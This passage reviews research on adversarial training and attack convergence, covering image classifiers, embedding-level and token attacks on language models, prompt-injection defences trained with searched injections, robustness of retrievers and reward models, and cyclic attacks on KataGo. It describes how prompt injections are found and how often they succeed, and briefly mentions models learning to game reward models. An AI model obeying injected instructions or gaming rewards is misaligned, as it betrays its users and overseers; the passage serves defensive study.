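Wei and colleagues attribute both the decline and its reversal at large budgets to which features the network learns. Some features are useful for several classes, such as wheels for automobiles and trucks. Early in training, these features lower the worst-case loss because they separate vehicles from animals. Later, when the loss is already low, wheels on an automobile still raise the score for "truck", and training with the usual labels penalises any probability given to the wrong class. The network can lower its training loss further by relying on features specific to one class, but it then has fewer features to use when an attack disturbs a new image.

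To measure this, they split each class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They averaged the contributions over attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. Their index is the sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Shared-feature index, best | Shared-feature index, final |
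|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At larger budgets the network never learned as many shared features, so it had fewer to lose. At 2/255, where there was little overfitting, the index hardly changed between the best and final networks. It also hardly changed when a second network supplied softer training labels, which give some probability to similar classes and are known to reduce robust overfitting.

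Wei and colleagues also prove a version of the idea for a linear model with three classes, where each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. Above a certain budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though some weight would make a correct answer under attack more likely. Softer labels raise this threshold.

The measurements are correlations, and a low index is not harmful in itself, since networks trained without attacks had lower values than most adversarially trained ones and did not overfit noticeably. The proof concerns the average loss over the entire data distribution, so the model drops shared features even with unlimited data. It therefore describes a mismatch between the training loss and classification errors, close to the one Robey and colleagues propose, more than memorisation of a finite training set. The proof also assumes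 an exact attack, so a more accurate inner maximisation would not stop the model from dropping shared features.

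## Language models and Go programs: attacks stopped before they converge

Researchers can run PGD on a photograph until the loss levels off, because pixel values vary almost continuously. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token cannot change slightly, so an attack has to replace whole tokens or add new ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token additions, and an attack can try only a tiny share of them.

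Gradients still give some guidance. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a gradient step usually leads to a vector that matches no token, so attacks on real text use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then run the model on many candidates to see which raise the loss. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the fastest such attacks take about one minute of GPU time per example. The paper's training set has 19,157 examples, so attacking each one once would take about 319 GPU-hours.

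### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Many researchers avoid this search by attacking the embeddings directly, or the vectors that a later layer of the model computes from them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tested both versions on language models turned into classifiers. Their training loop differs from the one for images in two ways. The K gradient steps change the embeddings or later-layer vectors, within a Euclidean budget ε, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on the original text and on the perturbed vectors.

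He and colleagues used 10 attack steps on embeddings and 8 on later layers. The later-layer attack starts at a random point and takes steps of length ε/5, so its eight steps can cover at most 1.6ε of the 2ε between opposite sides of the budget. Those eight steps account for about two-thirds of the training computation. He and colleagues did not vary the number of steps, so their results do not show whether a longer attack would train a more robust model.

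They also ran R2D2, which trains on attacks made of real tokens and reuses those it has already found. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it needed 22 times as much computation per update as later-layer training. The table shows how often, after training, an attack that appends ten tokens to the text changed a correct answer.

| Model and task | No defence | Trained on token attacks | Trained on later-layer perturbations |
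|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 97% | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 99% | 35% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 97% | 19% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 96% | 11% | 29% |
| Pythia-1.4B, password matching | 92% | 4% | 88% |

The training that used less compute did better on film reviews but gave almost no protection on password matching. The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, and He and colleagues suggest that training on internal vectors transfers poorly to additions about as long as the text itself. More attack steps might not fix this, because they would bring the perturbation closer to the worst point within the budget, while the vectors produced by a real text attack may lie outside it.

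The test attack was also short. It replaced one token in each of ten rounds, while the token attacks in R2D2's training ran for at least 11 rounds. He et al. tested each model on only 100 examples and left attacks with more computation to future work, so the true success rates could be considerably higher.

### Five attack steps compared with ten

Chen and colleagues varied the number of attack steps directly. They studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will obey them. The existing defence trains a model on injected instructions that follow fixed templates. Its loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a response that ignores the injection more likely relative to one that obeys it.

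For the comparison, Chen and colleagues added ten adjustable vectors to each injected instruction in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They adjusted these vectors for five or ten attack steps to make the model more likely to obey the instruction, then updated the model with DPO. In the table, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

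| Position of the vectors | Attack steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text only) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered through the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
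| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

Doubling the number of steps lowered attack success in all three positions, but it also made the model less capable. The loss in capability was greatest with the vectors between sentences, where the MMLU-Pro score fell by 19 points. None of the six versions resisted the test attacks as well as the model trained on fixed text.

The extra steps probably also enlarged the attack, so these results do not show that a better-converged attack harms the model. Chen and colleagues describe no limit on the size of the perturbation and no projection. They give a learning rate of 0.0005 for AdamW, an optimiser that typically moves each number by up to about the learning rate at every step. Five steps could move each number by about 0.0025, and ten by about 0.005. Doubling the size limit can lower accuracy by itself, and when Mianjy and Arora doubled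 it for images, clean accuracy fell by ten points. To test convergence alone, an experiment would hold both attacks to the same size limit by projection, with steps large enough for the shorter attack to reach that limit.

The test was also too weak to rank the defences, because it used fixed templates. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the same model with DPO on injections that they had found by searching over text. On the fixed templates, attacks against this copy succeeded 2.3% of the time, slightly more often than after training on fixed text. Under a search that could try up to 800 injections per example, attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 89.1% after training on fixed text. Chen and colleagues report no such search against the models trained with adjustable vectors, so those models' resistance to strong attacks is unknown.

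### Training on attacks found by searching text

In the search that Chen and colleagues used for training, one language model proposes eight injections for each example and another scores how far the defended model obeyed them. The search refines these proposals over 30 rounds, for 240 attempts in total. The trainer uses the injection with the highest score, even if that injection failed. The whole run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus calls to commercial models.

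They combined this search with a new loss, SecPO. DPO discourages the model from moving far from its original, insecure behaviour on injected text. SecPO instead compares the model with how the original model would respond without the injection. Changing the loss reduced the success rate of the 800-attempt search from 29.2% to 12.3%, so the gain came from the new loss as well as the stronger attack.

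After about 30 updates with the SecPO loss, the training search rarely found an effective injection, but the longer search succeeded against the finished model on about one example in eight. The two searches used different algorithms and different texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra attempts. It does show that a failed search during training is poor evidence that no effective injection remains, much like a false plateau on an image classifier. Chen and colleagues did not test numbers of attempts other than 240, so their results do not show how many are worth the compute.

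Training on attacks found against a different model can provide much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues saved the injections found against Llama and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on these injections with the SecPO loss, the 800-attempt search succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text with DPO. With DPO and the same saved injections, it succeeded 60.9% of the time.

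### Larger perturbations do not help against every attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether stronger adversarial training makes models that score text more robust to several types of attack. It studied retrievers, which find documents that match a search query, rerankers, which put those documents in order, and reward models, which rate a language model's answers.

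One of their training methods perturbs embeddings with a single PGD step. They strengthened this attack by raising ε, so the results concern its size rather than its convergence. The table gives the rank correlation between ε and robustness. A positive value means that robustness tended to rise with ε, and a value of 1 means that it always did.

| Test attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
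|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Inserted search query | 0.06 | −0.20 | – |

Larger perturbations helped against all three kinds of edit but gave mixed results against inserted text. Training on inserted text had nearly the opposite effect. For rerankers, it improved robustness to inserted sentences (0.76) but slightly reduced robustness to simple edits (−0.20). Even when an attack solves its own inner maximisation well, training on it may therefore do little to make the model robust to a different kind of attack.

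Even where training on embeddings helped, it mostly slowed the attacker down. With a medium ε, simple edits still defeated the reranker in 91.1% of cases, compared with 94.2% without adversarial training, but they needed 168 steps on average instead of 122. The test allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, and Tamber and colleagues warn that shorter tests make models look more robust than they are.

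Combining several training methods often improved robustness more than strengthening one. For reward models, attacks using simple edits succeeded 89.0% of the time after PGD training alone and 62.7% of the time after training that combined PGD with character edits, token swaps and inserted text.

### Computing the attack on a smaller model

Since the attack takes most of the computation, He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation in each step rather than the number of steps. They removed a quarter of the units in the model's MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of its parameters, and ran the attack on this smaller surrogate. They then applied the resulting perturbation to the full model and trained that model as usual.

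To choose which units to keep, they multiplied each unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. A large product means that the unit is both active and influential. Their Theorem 3 bounds what the attack loses by ignoring the other units:

G₁ + … + G_K ≤ Aη(M₁ + … + M_K) + a remainder

Gₛ is how much more the full model's loss would increase at step s if the step followed the full model's gradient instead of the surrogate's, starting from the same point. Mₛ measures the combined influence of the removed units, η is the step size, and A is a constant that depends on the model. The remainder becomes small relative to Kη as the steps shrink. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2Kp, where p is the chance that certain assumptions about the model fail.

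For example, if A = 1, η = 0.1 and every Mₛ is 0.2, the main term allows a total loss of up to 0.16 over 8 steps and 0.32 over 16. If p = 0.01, the guaranteed probability falls from 84% to 68%. More steps therefore weaken the guarantee unless the removed units lose influence as the attack proceeds.

The theorem also does not show whether either attack converges. It compares single steps taken from the same points, but a full-model attack would follow its own path and might end at a different peak. The proof assumes that the surrogate's gradient exactly matches the full model's gradient on the units that remain.

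In experiments on film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, every attack took eight steps, but the choice of units still mattered a great deal. The table shows the success of token attacks on the trained model.

| Units removed from the surrogate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25%, least influential | 33% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 95% |
| 50%, least influential | 89% |
| 75%, least influential | 95% |

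Removing the least influential quarter reduced the computation per update by about 20%. Removing a random quarter made training almost useless. Without any defence, attacks succeeded against 97% of examples. Eight steps in a poor direction can achieve very little, so the number of steps alone is not a good measure of an attack's strength.

Training against a less exact attack can also make a model more robust. On the spam task, removing the least influential quarter of the units lowered attack success from 26% to 8%, but removing half raised it to 76%. He and colleagues suggest that the least influential quarter may have added noise to the attack. The result comes from one small test set.

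### An attack that continues from batch to batch

Another way to save computation is to keep the perturbation from one batch and improve it on the next, instead of starting from scratch. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this in a method for understanding how a small language model works. They split the model's weights into 38,912 simple pieces and train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output nearly unchanged.

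The attack looks for the combination of pieces whose removal changes the output most. If the second network assigns a piece an importance g between 0 and 1, the attack can keep any share of that piece from g to 1. The attack therefore perturbs the model's weights rather than its text, but the problem has the same min-max form. Training with random removals was not enough, because an attack could still find combinations that made the model worse than random guessing.

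The attack takes only three gradient steps per batch, but it starts from where it ended on the previous batch. Across 400,000 batches, that adds up to 1.2 million steps. The texts change with every batch and the pieces change with every update, so the problem the attack is optimizing keeps changing.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but unprincipled. They warn that training might trap the attack at a local extremum, making the adversarial loss useless. The attack would keep returning much the same removals, and training could lower the loss on those without protecting the model against others. They therefore test with attacks that start anew on each batch and take more steps.

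| Steps in the fresh attack | Change in output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would score at most about 10.8, so the longer attacks did much more than erase what the model knew. The divergence shows no sign of a plateau even at 320 steps. The results are consistent with a trapped training attack, but three steps per batch may also have been too weak, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

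A global maximum would be the wrong goal in this application anyway. Unimportant pieces add small random errors to the output, which usually cancel out. An unrestricted attack could remove only the pieces whose errors push the output in one direction, so that the remaining errors add up. Bushnaq and colleagues think this makes the test too strict, because nobody editing the model would choose such a combination by accident. They therefore make the fresh attack use the same choices for every text in a batch, which forces it to rely on more systematic flaws.

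### Go programs and attackers that learn

A language model can also act as the attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is trained to earn high scores from a reward model and may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Language models trained with Tamber and colleagues' more robust reward models drifted less from their original behaviour, and a judge model slightly preferred their answers.

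A contest like this is easier to judge in the board game Go, because every game has a winner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, but an earlier attacker beat one version of it in 97% of games. The attacker used a cyclic attack, luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

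In Go, the attacker can make any legal move, and Tseng and colleagues limit the computation spent on its training instead of setting a perturbation budget. The attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It can query KataGo's network but cannot compute gradients through it. The inner maximisation is therefore a reinforcement-learning run, and there is no practical test for whether the attacker has found the best strategy.

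Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds.

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levels off.
2. Freeze KataGo and continue training the attacker until it wins most games at a chosen level of KataGo's search, or its computation runs out.

The attacker's training thus ends when it succeeds or reaches a compute limit, not when it converges. Each new defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, at least when it searched 256 positions per move. It could usually beat all the earlier attackers too, but the next attacker usually found a new variant of the attack. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, by contrast, exact best responses returned to the same choices forever.

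The final defender was still vulnerable, and so were versions of KataGo whose developer had added hand-picked attack positions to their training. In the table, "search" is the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman when it examines 64 or more.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of KataGo's |
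|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, hand-picked positions | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-picked positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| May 2024, hand-picked positions | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

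The separately trained attacker is the most informative test of the nine rounds, because it had never played any of the intermediate defenders. It began from an early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker and still learned a cyclic attack. After 500 days of computation on a single GPU, it won over 60% of games against a defender searching 256 positions. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended program. More search helped the defender, and training an attacker to overcome it took more computation.

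The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than the others, beat every earlier defender, even when the defender searched many positions. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had done relatively badly against the defenders they were trained to beat, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that these attackers had become stuck in local minima during training. Their poor results, which alone would suggest that KataGo had become robust, reflected incomplete attacks. The defenders in those rounds were probably no more robust than the final one.

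Human players find the variants of the cyclic attack similar and about equally easy to stop. KataGo learned to stop each variant without learning a general defence. Replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training has too little variety because it plays mainly against itself. If so, training each attacker for longer would expose more of the remaining weaknesses, but the defender would still need to generalise to attacks it had not seen.
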